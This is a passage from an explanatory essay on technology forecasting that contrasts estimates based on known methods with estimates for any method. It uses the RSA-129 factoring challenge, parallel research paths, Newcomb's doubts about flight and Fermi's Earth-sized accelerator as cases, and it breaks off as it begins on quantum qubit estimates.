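# Forecasting breakthroughs when known methods may not be enough

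## What is the difference between the time with known methods and the time by any method?

A forecast of when people will reach a technical goal depends on which methods the forecaster counts. A *known-method estimate* is the time needed to reach the goal using only techniques that exist today. An *any-method estimate* is the time until somebody reaches it by whatever technique works first, including techniques that nobody has invented yet. The gap between the two matters a good deal for artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers disagree about whether present methods will be enough. The gap is easier to see in a completed case with exact numbers, the 129-digit number that three computer scientists published as a challenge in 1977.

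The three were Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and their new encryption method, RSA, bears their initials. Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column for August 1977, *A new kind of cipher*, printed an English sentence that they had encrypted with the 129-digit number, along with their offer of $100 to the first reader who decoded it. In practice, decoding it meant factoring the number, which is finding the primes that multiply together to give it. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product, and RSA relies on that difference.

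Rivest told Gardner that factoring the product of two 63-digit primes would take about 40 quadrillion (4 × 10^16) years with the best algorithm known and the fastest computers of the day. That product has only 125 or 126 digits. The challenge number was longer, and so somewhat harder to factor. A team of volunteers factored the challenge number on 2 April 1994, not quite 17 years after the column, and recovered the sentence "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

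### How the team did it

*The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, reports using a version of the quadratic sieve, an algorithm Carl Pomerance devised in 1981. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, explains the idea with small numbers. The number 8051 is 90² − 7², so it factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Such squares are seldom this easy to find for large numbers. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik saw that it is enough to find two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number.

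To factor 2041, we can square 46, 47, 49 and 51 and subtract 2041 from each square, which gives 75, 168, 360 and 560. None of these is a square, but their product is 50,400², because each of their small prime factors appears an even number of times in it. This means (46 × 47 × 49 × 51)² and 50,400² differ by a multiple of 2041, and a routine search for common divisors then yields the factor 13. For a large number, the slow part is finding enough results that break up entirely into small primes. Pomerance's sieve finds these in bulk, whereas earlier methods tested candidates one at a time.

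About 600 people ran the search for eight months on more than 1,600 machines, ranging from small PCs to Cray supercomputers and including a couple of fax machines. A parallel computer then spent 45 hours looking for combinations that would give matching squares. The first three combinations failed, and the fourth gave the number's factors. Atkins and colleagues estimate that the whole effort took 4,000 to 6,000 mips-years. A mips-year is the work done in a year by a computer that carries out a million instructions a second. They admit that the estimate involves "energetic handwaving", since the speed of a sieve depends as much on a machine's memory as on its processor.

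### Faster machines or better algorithms?

Almost all of the gap between the estimate and the event came from algorithms, because Rivest had assumed a much faster computer than the volunteers had. In his letter to Gardner, he assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers, and take the remainder after dividing by a third number, in one nanosecond, a detail Gardner's column left out. Atkins and colleagues thought such a machine was only just conceivable in 1994, and rated it at about 3 million mips. Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered* puts the volunteers' combined computing power at the equivalent of about 750 ten-mips machines, or 7,500 mips, one four-hundredth of what Rivest had assumed.

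The table compares the old and new methods on both sets of hardware. The entry for the old method on the volunteers' machines is calculated from the team's figures, on the generous assumption that the old method divides perfectly among many computers.

| Hardware | Method probably behind the 1977 estimate | Methods available in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's imaginary machine | 40 quadrillion years as published; 4 quadrillion as recalculated in 1994 | About two months (elliptic curve method); under a day (quadratic sieve, if memory speed keeps up) |
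| The volunteers' machines | More than a quintillion (10^18) years | Eight months |

Atkins and colleagues credit better methods alone with a speed-up of 240 quadrillion times on the same hardware, and that figure is for the elliptic curve method, the slower of the two new ones. Faster machines made the job easier, but their effect was much smaller. A Sparc 10 workstation of the early 1990s ran at about 35 mips, compared with one mips for the VAX computers of RSA's early days. Using the quadratic sieve, 1,600 of those VAXes could have done the job in roughly three years if they had enough memory, whereas no collection of machines on Earth could have done it with the old method.

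The original estimate was probably also a plain mistake, too high by a factor of ten. Forty quadrillion years on the imaginary machine comes to 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications. Pollard's rho method, probably the fastest then available with a published running time, needs at most 1.3 × 10^32. Atkins and colleagues guess that Rivest used this method and miscounted the zeros, but Rivest told them that he could not recall how he had got the figure. Chandler (2011) reports in *Rivest unlocks cryptography's past, looks toward future* that Rivest has since conceded it was a bit of an overestimate. Rivest calls it "infamous" in *The Early Days of RSA*, the slides of his Turing Award lecture.

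A tenfold slip hardly matters at this scale, but the choice of method does, because the list of known methods was out of date. Lehigh University's *Factoring method chronology* dates the first of a fundamentally faster class of algorithms to 1975, two years before the column. By the time the inventors published their full paper in February 1978, they had switched to a formula for an unpublished sieve by Richard Schroeppel. For a number n, the formula gives roughly exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)) steps. At a million steps a second, the challenge number would take about 19,000 years, which is presumably the source of the "some 20,000 years" that Memorial University attributes to the inventors. The formula is crude, and Atkins and colleagues object to the way people drop its error term. But the estimate had fallen by a factor of about two trillion within months, even though the assumed machine was far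 slower, because somebody had asked the right specialist. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ronald L. Rivest* (2017), Rivest describes factoring in 1977 as an arcane subspecialty in which few people did research.

### Three different waits

The case contains three quantities that are easy to confuse. All of them are waiting times, counted from the day of the estimate.

1. *The time with methods frozen as they are.* Today's algorithm runs on the machine that the forecaster specifies, and neither gets any better. For RSA this was 40 quadrillion years, or 4 quadrillion with the zero put right.
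2. *The time with known methods improving at their usual rate.* Engineers tune the same methods and run them on faster machines, but nobody finds a new one. Pomerance describes computing power per dollar as doubling every one and a half to two years. Cutting 4 quadrillion years to one takes about 52 doublings, so the wait would have been roughly 80 to 100 years, starting from a machine that did not exist.
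3. *The time by any method.* This turned out to be just under 17 years.

The frozen and the improving versions are both known-method estimates, and a forecaster who quotes one should state which it is.

An engineer has to plan around the time with known methods, because nobody can schedule an idea that does not exist yet. The 1994 team had to estimate how much disk space, memory and computation the job would take without knowing how many machines volunteers would offer, and experience with known methods served them well. Scaling up from a 120-digit number that had taken about 825 mips-years gives roughly 4,200 mips-years for the challenge number, at the low end of what the job actually took. This kind of estimate can be very good over a short stretch, with a method that people understand.

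The improving version estimates how far the present line of work will go if it keeps its pace. Rivest used it for a later puzzle, set in 1999, that required some 79 trillion calculations done one after another. He estimated that a solver who moved to the fastest available chip every year would need 35 years. The Register (2019) reports that a programmer, Bernard Fabrot, finished about 15 years early with a few lines of code and a free mathematics library, and attributes the error to hardware improving faster than Rivest had expected. So the improving version can be badly wrong even when nobody finds a new method.

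Anyone who must act on the date itself needs the any-method estimate. A bank that encrypts a record today wants to know when a thief might read it, whichever algorithm the thief uses. Gardner partly separated the two questions. He gave the 40 quadrillion years as a figure for the best algorithm known, and added that the inventors had no proof that nobody would ever find a fast one. But he also reported that they thought this extremely remote, and he wrote of "practical impossibility, in any foreseeable future", which treats the known-method figure as a forecast for any method. Cook, in *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article*, points out that the inventors staked only $100 on it. Rivest, who later helped to found a company on RSA, counted among its business risks that somebody might develop a great factoring algorithm, in which case the technology "just goes poof".

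Some forecasts from the period did allow for any method, and they were wrong by much less. In 1976 the mathematician Richard Guy wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored hard 80-digit numbers before the end of the century. By 1990 the record for the quadratic sieve was 116 digits. Guy was too pessimistic by about a decade, which is an ordinary error for a forecast.

### The basic terms

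Several terms that AI forecasters use also apply to factoring. A *breakthrough* is a new method that makes a goal feasible, or reduces the resources it requires far more than routine improvement would. A *paradigm* is a family of methods that share a basic approach, such as large language models trained on text, or the search for matching squares that began with Kraitchik. *Scaling* means getting more out of a method by giving it more resources, as the 1994 team did by recruiting more computers, or as an AI company does by using a larger model and more data.

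*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train an AI model. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, in the spring of 1996, a newer algorithm, the number field sieve, factored a 130-digit number in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, so ten times the physical compute with algorithms four times as efficient gives 40 times the effective compute.

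A *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A *median forecast* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A constant hazard rate of 4% a year puts the median 17 years away, because the chance that the event has still not happened by then is 0.96 to the 17th power, which is almost exactly one half. Some of the remaining probability falls long after that date.

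*General AI*, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Forecasters' definitions differ, some of them a great deal, so a date for AGI is of little use without the forecaster's definition.

### When does an improved method become a new one?

The distinction between known and unknown methods is less sharp than it sounds. Pomerance built the quadratic sieve from Kraitchik's squares, John Brillhart and Michael Morrison's bookkeeping scheme, Schroeppel's way of analysing running times, and the sieve of Eratosthenes, which is more than two thousand years old. A sceptic could call it a clever combination of existing methods. Yet factoring 50-digit numbers was only becoming commonplace in 1980, and by 1990 the quadratic sieve had more than doubled that length.

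The same algorithm can also be a useful refinement for one goal and a breakthrough for a larger one. In experiments, the number field sieve matched the quadratic sieve's speed somewhere below 116 digits. At 130 digits it was about seven times faster, and its lead keeps growing with the length of the number. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would be a different paradigm by any definition, since it would factor by exploiting different physics.

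Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a result came from known methods or a new one. In September 2026 an engineer named Eric Lu published a factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, and said almost nothing about how he found it. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* quotes Emmanuele Thomé, who helped to factor the 250-digit record number in 2020, as expecting the larger number to take about three times as much work. Existing algorithms would therefore have been enough, given a lot of time, but that does not show that Lu used them.

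A forecaster has to state which methods count as known. In 1977, counting only methods with a published running time led to an estimate of quadrillions of years. Someone who had counted Kraitchik's whole family of methods as known, and allowed for refinements, could have classed the 1994 factorization as a success for known methods.

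## Why can the known-method estimate be far too long, and when is it too short?

Once a forecaster has decided which methods count as known, simple arithmetic connects the two estimates. Several routes may lead to the same goal, and people reach it as soon as one of them succeeds. The any-method time is therefore the shortest of the times that the separate routes would take:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

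A route that never works has an infinite time, so it doesn't affect T. The known route is in the list, so T can't be longer than that route's true time. An extra route can shorten T or leave it unchanged, but it can't lengthen T unless it draws people or money away from the other routes.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so the forecaster has to work with probabilities. Let Sᵢ(t) be the chance that route i has not succeeded by year t. Suppose also that the routes are independent, so that learning how one of them fares would not change the odds on the rest. The goal is still out of reach at year t only if every route has failed so far, and the chance of that is the product of the separate chances:

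S(t) = S₁(t) × S₂(t) × … × Sₙ(t)

### A certain route and an uncertain one

Suppose the known route is certain to reach the goal in exactly 60 years, and a new method that would reach it immediately arrives at a constant rate of 0.03 a year. Before year 60, only a new method can reach the goal, so the chance that it is still unreached after t years is e^(−0.03t). This chance falls to one half after ln 2 ÷ 0.03 years, or about 23 years. The known route sets the date only if no new method arrives within 60 years, which has a probability of e^(−1.8), or about 17%.

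The result depends heavily on the rate of 0.03, which is an assumption. It is hard to find a defensible rate for a real technology.

| Arrival rate of a new method (per year) | Chance of reaching the goal within 10 years | Median wait | Chance that the 60-year route decides the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 60 years | 55% |
| 0.03 | 26% | 23 years | 17% |
| 0.06 | 45% | 12 years | 3% |

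The known route sets the median only when the arrival rate is below about 0.012 a year. Above that, making the known route longer does not change the median. At a rate of 0.03, the median would still be 23 years if the known route took 600 years instead of 60, or even Rivest's 40 quadrillion. At such rates, finding out whether the known route takes 60 years or 90 would not help a forecaster estimate the median date. It would matter only for cases in which no new method appears for a very long time.

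Several poor prospects can together amount to a good one, because the rates of independent routes add up. Three lines of research at 0.01 a year each are as good as one at 0.03. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) considers planners who run several research projects at once towards one goal. If each project fails with probability q, all N of them fail with probability q^N. In one example, each project has only a 5% chance of success, and the planner wants to be 95% sure that at least one succeeds. The cheapest schedule starts six projects in the first period and then, for as long as none has worked, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the periods after it, for a total of up to 60.

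The atomic bomb project shows how hard it can be to predict which method will succeed. According to Scherer, American authorities first backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each estimated in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 planners favoured gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. The centrifuge proved intractable, and they cancelled its production plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A forecaster who had based the bomb's date on the centrifuge would have been wrong, even though it was one of the two favourites.

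### Why do people miss the other routes?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that most technological goals are *disjunctive*, meaning that any one sufficient method will do. In Branwen's view, pessimists mistakenly treat these goals as *conjunctive*, as if every step of one particular design had to work.

A plan that needs all seven of its steps to work, each with a 90% chance, succeeds only 48% of the time. Seven independent long shots at 10% each give a 52% chance that at least one succeeds. If each step in the seven-step plan had an equally good, independent substitute, its chance of success would rise to 93%.

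A critic typically finds a weak step in the design and concludes that the goal is out of reach. As Gwern says, this may be a perfectly good criticism of the design. But the forecaster also has to consider other ways of doing that step, and designs that don't need it. Someone could have correctly told the Wright brothers that their machine would never fly as a bird does, but it would not have followed that people would never fly. Similarly, engineers could have had sound physical reasons to expect vacuum tubes to stop shrinking, but computers kept shrinking because transistors replaced the tubes.

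Research on judgment supports part of this. In a passage reprinted on the website Farnam Street, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explain that people start from the probability of a single event and adjust it too little. They therefore overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will succeed and underestimate the chance that at least one of several alternatives will. Gwern complains of the second error. The first has the opposite effect, making people too confident that a long plan will work. So the same forecaster can easily be too optimistic about the known route and too pessimistic about everything else.

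Alternatives missing from the list are a further problem. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with a final branch for "all other problems". When the researchers left out some of the named branches, people should have given the final branch much more weight, but they were quite insensitive to what was missing. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they too failed to adjust completely.

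These experiments were about causes of failure, so applying them to routes to success is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable for methods, since "some technique nobody has thought of" is the sort of entry that ends up under "all other". People can also make the opposite error. *Fault Trees* reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches. An enthusiast who lists ten variants of one idea as ten routes will overestimate the chance that one of them works, because whatever defeats the first variant may well defeat the other nine.

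### Gwern's bet on genome synthesis

Gwern's most detailed comparison is between two ways of producing human embryos with a chosen set of genetic variants. In *iterated embryo selection*, laboratory staff would read the DNA of a batch of embryos, pick the best, turn their cells into new sperm and eggs, and repeat. This would fit many generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* traces the current form of the idea to Carl Shulman in 2009 and identifies making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells as the main obstacle. In *genome synthesis*, chemists would build the desired DNA from scratch.

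Iterated selection was well ahead of DNA synthesis when Gwern compared them, but Gwern bet on synthesis. There is probably only one effective procedure for taking cells through the whole selection cycle, and a failure at any stage ends the cycle. Chemists can join DNA by many competing methods, so if one stalls they can switch to another.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern's longer survey, roughly estimates that iterated selection would take more than 10 years and cost perhaps $1 million to $100 million, while synthesizing a whole genome would take more than 15 years and cost $30 million to $1 billion. Although iterated selection has the shorter minimum time, Gwern considers it impossible to say when it will arrive, because there is no cost curve or regular trend to extrapolate. The cost of synthesis has fallen fairly smoothly for decades, and Gwern very loosely expects whole-genome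 synthesis between 2030 and 2040.

The argument is sensible, but it covers only the writing of DNA. Whichever method chemists use, the result must be a working genome inside a living embryo. Gwern's survey mentions one remaining difficulty, getting the DNA's chemical markings (methylation) right. Chemists may have many ways to write DNA, and only one has to work, but after that step synthesis may need just as many things to go right as selection does. Gwern still judges the obstacles to selection to be greater, but this is an opinion about biology and does not follow from the number of ways to write DNA.

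Counting routes is also better evidence of whether a goal is achievable than of when. Gwern acknowledges much of this in another essay, *Timing Technology*, which argues that people can foresee progress long before it happens but cannot get the exact timing right, because of bottlenecks. To estimate a date, a forecaster still needs a rate for each route.

### Does a slow route attract competitors?

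The example with the 60-year route treated the arrival rate as fixed, but it probably depends on how bad the known route is. A new method that reaches the goal in ten years delivers the benefits 50 years sooner if the known route takes 60 years, but only two years sooner if it takes 12. People therefore have more reason to look for another method when the known route is long and expensive, which widens the gap between the any-method and known-method dates.

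Economic research on R&D lends support to this. In Scherer's calculations, the best number of independent projects is higher when success would bring a larger yearly benefit and when each project is less likely to succeed. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) finds the case for parallel projects clearest when the advance is large, when planners are very unsure which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

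Scherer retells a later example from Nelson about a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of being a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two, it is $88 million and 50.8 months, so the second prototype saves more than it costs. A third would save about four more months but raise the expected cost to nearly $91 million. The gains shrink because an additional prototype helps only when all the others are poor designs.

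These results describe what a sensible planner should do, and Scherer says there is no systematic evidence on how widely planners do it. Would-be inventors also need ideas to start from. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin observe in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that many of the possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge, so solutions are "in the air" along with the problems. A valuable goal can therefore attract many people quickly. But if they all choose from the same public strategies, they may also reach the same dead ends, and doubling the number of researchers will then less than double the rate of breakthroughs.

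### Waiting for something better

A long estimate can also tempt people to put off the known route, which is sometimes the right decision. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, December 1999) works out when a long computer calculation would finish sooner if its owner waited and bought a faster machine. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If the owner waits s months, a calculation that would take N months on today's machine takes N × 2^(−s/18) months on the new one. The total time, s + N × 2^(−s/18), is smallest when the calculation takes 18 ÷ ln 2 months, or about 26, on the new machine. The owner should therefore start at once if the calculation would take 26 months or less today, and otherwise wait until a new machine could do it in 26.

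For a long job that would take N months on today's machine, the earliest possible finish is 26 × (1 + ln(N/26)) months away. A job of 100 years on today's machine could be finished in about 10 years, a job of 10,000 years in about 20, and a job of a million years in about 30. These savings come entirely from using the improving version of the known-method estimate instead of the frozen one, and they depend on the improvement continuing.

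The same mathematics applies to space travel, where progress is slower. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, finds that the top speed of vehicles doubled about every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 probe. If that trend continued, the fastest way to make a journey that takes 100 years at today's speed would be to wait 33 years before launching and arrive about 55 years from now. Waiting would not help for journeys that take less than about 22 years. These results depend strongly on the assumed growth rate. Andrew Kennedy, whose earlier calculation Heller extends, assumed growth of 1.4% a year instead of 4.7%, and put the earliest arrival at Barnard's star 712 years after 2006.

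Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and he points out that speeds in the historical record jump whenever a new technology comes in. Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to use lasers to push tiny sails to a fifth of the speed of light, would be another such jump. If it launched in about 2040, as its planners proposed, it would reach that speed roughly 150 years sooner than growth at the historical rate would. A forecaster who used the smooth trend as an any-method estimate would miss that possibility.

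The temptation to wait can also stop anyone from setting off. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) describes the "incessant obsolescence postulate", which says that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will arrive sooner and with better equipment. The paper treats this as one obstacle to launching any mission, but accepts that the postulate eventually stops applying.

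Suppose, in the 60-year example, that the people who could start the known route spend 20 years hoping for something better. If a better method arrives at a rate of 0.03 per year, there is a 55% chance that none arrives in that time, and the known route will then finish in year 80 instead of year 60. This delay leaves the median wait at 23 years but raises the chance of still waiting after year 60 from zero to 17%.

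### When is the known-method date an upper bound?

A known-method estimate gives a latest date only if the method can reach the goal, the estimate allows for realistic delays, and someone starts on time and continues until the work is done. If these conditions hold and the estimate is a probability distribution, the median date for reaching the goal by any method cannot be later than the median date for the known method. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who both write about the risks of AI, have argued over how useful such an upper bound is for AI.

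The known-method estimate fails most seriously when the method can never reach the goal, however much money or computing power people give it. For example, a known route might take ten years and have only a 10% chance of working, while alternatives again arrive at a rate of 0.03 a year. Just before year 10, the chance that the goal is still unreached is e^(−0.3), or 74%. The known route then succeeds or fails for good, which cuts that chance to 67%. Ten years would therefore be wrong as a latest date two times out of three. After year 10 only the alternatives are left, and the chance does not fall to one half until ln(1.8) ÷ 0.03 years from the start, or a little under 20 years.

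In this example, ten years would be the median only if the known method had about a one-in-three chance of working. So a forecaster with a short known-method estimate should spend most of their effort judging whether the method will work at all. With a long estimate, the arrival rate of alternatives matters more.

Delays are a milder problem, but they are common. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the *planning fallacy*, and overrating long chains of steps would contribute to it. Overruns affect a forecast most when the known route was likely to succeed first. If a ten-year route that is certain to work takes 20 years instead, the median doubles from 10 years to 20. In the 60-year example, an overrun to 90 years leaves the median at 23 years.

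Finally, people may never carry out a route that would work. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives human cloning as an example. Everyone assumed that somebody would have done it long ago, but as far as anyone knows nobody has. A known-method estimate often means "ten years from whenever somebody pays for it", and readers tend to overlook the condition about funding.

### What if the other routes are no help?

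Even where the known-method date is a sound upper bound, the true date may not be much earlier. The 23-year median depends on the alternatives being independent, but real alternatives often share requirements. If every route needs a component that takes 40 years to develop, the goal is at least 40 years away, however many routes there are.

A forecaster may also be unsure whether any alternative exists. In the earlier example with a certain 60-year route, there might be an even chance that new methods arrive at a rate of 0.06 a year and an even chance that there are none to find. The average rate is still 0.03, but the known route now decides the date in 51% of cases instead of 17%, and the median rises from 23 years to 60. This is the strongest reason to distrust the simple calculation, because a forecaster who picks 0.03 as a compromise between "soon" and "never" gets a much earlier median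 than the doubt or the evidence justifies.

Physical law can rule out every method, or set a minimum time that applies to all of them. Alpha Centauri is about 4.3 light-years away, so no method can get a probe there in less than about 4.3 years. Gwern accepts arguments of this kind, but warns that the proof has to apply to the goal itself. For example, a proof that no algorithm can solve every case of a problem quickly does not rule out an algorithm that gives good enough answers to the cases people care about.

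## What happened when past technologies were judged by the methods of their day?

In a chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, concluded that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could make a practical machine in which people would fly long distances. He thought this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. Newcomb says in the preface that the chapter came mainly from an article in The Independent, which the magazine published in October 1903.

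Newcomb carefully limited his claim to known methods, by which he thought people would never fly. He allowed that they might fly if somebody discovered a new force and a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity. He thought only a bold prophet would set limits to such discoveries, so he left open whether people would ever fly by some other method.

Newcomb's main argument was that enlarging a flying machine makes flight harder, because doubling every dimension increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. His earlier article, *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), concludes that a watchmaker will build the first successful flyer and that it will carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would require something like a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. He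 also saw no safe way to land, because only speed keeps the machine up and a pilot who slowed down would fall.

The rule is correct, but it doesn't determine how large a workable machine can be, and Newcomb never calculated that. He also weakened his own case by accepting that a plane ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer could escape the rule by changing the machine's shape as it grew, and Newcomb agreed. Newcomb's imaginary metal sheet would weigh about 1.1 tonnes in aluminium, so the missing property was stiffness. The Wright brothers got stiffness by bracing two cloth-covered wooden wings with struts and wire. Newcomb wrote only of steam and electric power, but the machine the Wrights flew on 17 December 1903 had a petrol engine.

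All of these were known substances and forces. The Wrights mainly added a way to balance and steer in the air, which Newcomb would presumably have classed among the "mere ingenious contrivances" he expected to fail. His estimate was therefore wrong even as a judgment of known methods, because he had left some of them out.

Newcomb's prediction specified long distances, so the longest flight of December 1903, which covered 852 feet, did not disprove it. By October 1905 the Wrights had flown 24 miles. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew in stages from St. Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's sentence. Depending on which flight counts as long, what Newcomb had ruled out happened within two to eight years of the first flights.

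*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reprints a passage from a 1903 New York Times article, "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Its writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with none ten thousand, and guessed from this that mathematicians and mechanics would need one to ten million years. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), from an association of aircraft enthusiasts, counts 69 days from the article to the Wrights' flight. This failure is more famous than Newcomb's but is weaker evidence, because the writer had no particular method in mind and was making fun of inventors. A more interesting guess came from Wilbur Wright, who gloomily predicted two years before he flew that powered flight would take a thousand years.

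### Fermi's accelerator around the Earth

In January 1954, the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a talk to the American Physical Society in which he drew on the past success of particle accelerators to imagine their future. These machines drive protons or electrons to high energies and smash them into a target. *The International Linear Collider* (Battaglia, 2007) describes the accelerator Fermi imagined as a ring as large as the Earth, with 2-tesla magnets, that would give protons an energy of 5 × 10^15 electronvolts (eV). Fermi projected it for 1994, at a cost of $170 billion. He was at least half joking, and the magazine of the American Institute of Physics described the talk at the time as being about the "allegedly logical consequences of accelerator progress".

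The date came from a chart by Stanley Livingston, an accelerator builder, who had plotted the highest energy achieved against the year. *Collider Experiment* puts the chart's slope at about 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, or a factor of about 30. The Bevatron, which started up in California in 1954, reached 6.2 × 10^9 eV. Forty years at that slope multiplies the energy by a million and gives 6.2 × 10^15 eV in 1994, close to Fermi's figure.

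No single type of accelerator kept up this pace. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton produced a nuclear reaction in 1932 with a stack of capacitors and diodes that multiplied a voltage, but *Particle accelerators* (2014) puts the limit of that design at about a million volts. Circular machines went much further, but at first their magnets held the beam together only weakly, so the beam spread out and the magnets around it had to be enormous. Physicists thought such machines would reach no more than about 10 GeV. In 1952 Ernest Courant, Livingston and Hartland Snyder published a scheme, which Nicholas Christofilos had found independently, for squeezing the beam alternately in two directions. This kept the beam thin and the magnets small. CERN, the new European laboratory, adopted the scheme at once for its first large machine. Hübner quotes one of CERN's leaders calling this an "adventurous high-risk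 high-gain course of action". By 1960 a machine at Brookhaven in New York State had reached 33 GeV.

The next big idea was to collide two beams. When a fast proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Only about √(2Em) is left for making new particles, where E is the beam's energy and m is the proton's mass expressed as energy, 0.94 GeV. For Fermi's beam, this is about 3 × 10^12 eV, or 3 TeV. When two equal beams meet head-on, all of their energy is available, so two 1.5 TeV beams would provide as much energy for new particles as one 5,000 TeV beam hitting a stationary target.

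Scientific American's *Next-Gen Particle Accelerators to Surpass Large Hadron Collider* calls Fermi's calculation "simple but depressing". It compares his ring, 8,000 km in radius, with that of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which is about 4 km in radius and passed 3 TeV in 2010. Fermi's estimate of $170 billion would be well over $1 trillion in today's money, while the LHC cost about $10 billion. Colliding beams and stronger magnets made the smaller, cheaper machine possible.

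Battaglia draws the opposite lesson from the same talk. Nobody could build Fermi's machine, and accelerators have since "irrevocably fallen off" Livingston's curve. The two readings are compatible because Fermi estimated the machine's size and cost differently from its date. He assumed the methods of 1954 when estimating size and cost, and was far too pessimistic. His date came from a trend that ran across many methods, and was somewhat too optimistic. The best machine of 1994, the Tevatron near Chicago, collided protons and antiprotons at just under 2 TeV, and accelerators reached 3 TeV 16 years later than he predicted.

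### Envelope curves

In the 1960s the physicist Robert Ayres generalized this sort of extrapolation into *envelope-curve forecasting*. The forecaster chooses a measure of performance that doesn't depend on how people achieve it, such as the energy of a collision or the light a lamp gives per watt. A single technique usually improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches its limits. The envelope is a smooth curve drawn over the tops of the successive techniques' curves. The forecaster extends the envelope and ignores the curve of whichever technique currently leads.

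The result is an estimate that covers any method, including ones nobody can name yet. In 1951, someone who extended the curve for weakly focused machines would have expected energies to stall near 10 GeV, while someone who extended the envelope would have correctly expected them to pass 10 GeV within the decade. The envelope forecast assumes that new methods will keep arriving at the old rate and that people will keep paying for them.

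For accelerators, the second assumption failed. If beam energy grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, collision energy grows by a factor of about 5.6 per decade. If Fermi's line had continued from 3 TeV in 1994, it would have passed 500 TeV by 2024, but the LHC reaches 13.6 TeV. Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, says that colliding beams still have some potential but that their progress "has slowed down considerably".

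Physics was not the main obstacle to higher collider energies. Physics Today's *Does accelerator based particle physics have a future* finds that the power supply would not limit proton machines below hundreds of TeV, and looks to economic and social causes. The United States cancelled its Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, partway through construction. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* lays out a series of machines that would have continued the Livingston chart to 1,000 TeV, but calls the costs of any plan that kept to the historical pace "extremely challenging". According to *The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* (2026), the LHC will run until about 2041. The first stage of CERN's proposed successor would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs and collide electrons with positrons at energies well below the LHC's.

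A promising new method may also take a long time to become useful. Battaglia reported in 2007 that physicists had used a laser pulse to accelerate electrons to 1 GeV in 3.3 cm, which is at least 150 times the energy per metre that conventional accelerating cavities can provide. Almost two decades later, nobody has built a collider that works this way. An envelope can also reach a physical limit. No lamp can turn more than 100% of its electricity into light, however many new kinds of lamp people invent.

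### Qubits needed to break RSA-2048

A forecaster can also extrapolate the resources that a goal requires. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer factor the numbers behind RSA encryption. *Qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits, make frequent errors, so designers spread each reliable *logical* qubit over hundreds or thousands of *physical* ones. The usual benchmark is the number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2,048-bit number, which is a common size for RSA and much larger than the 129-digit challenge number.

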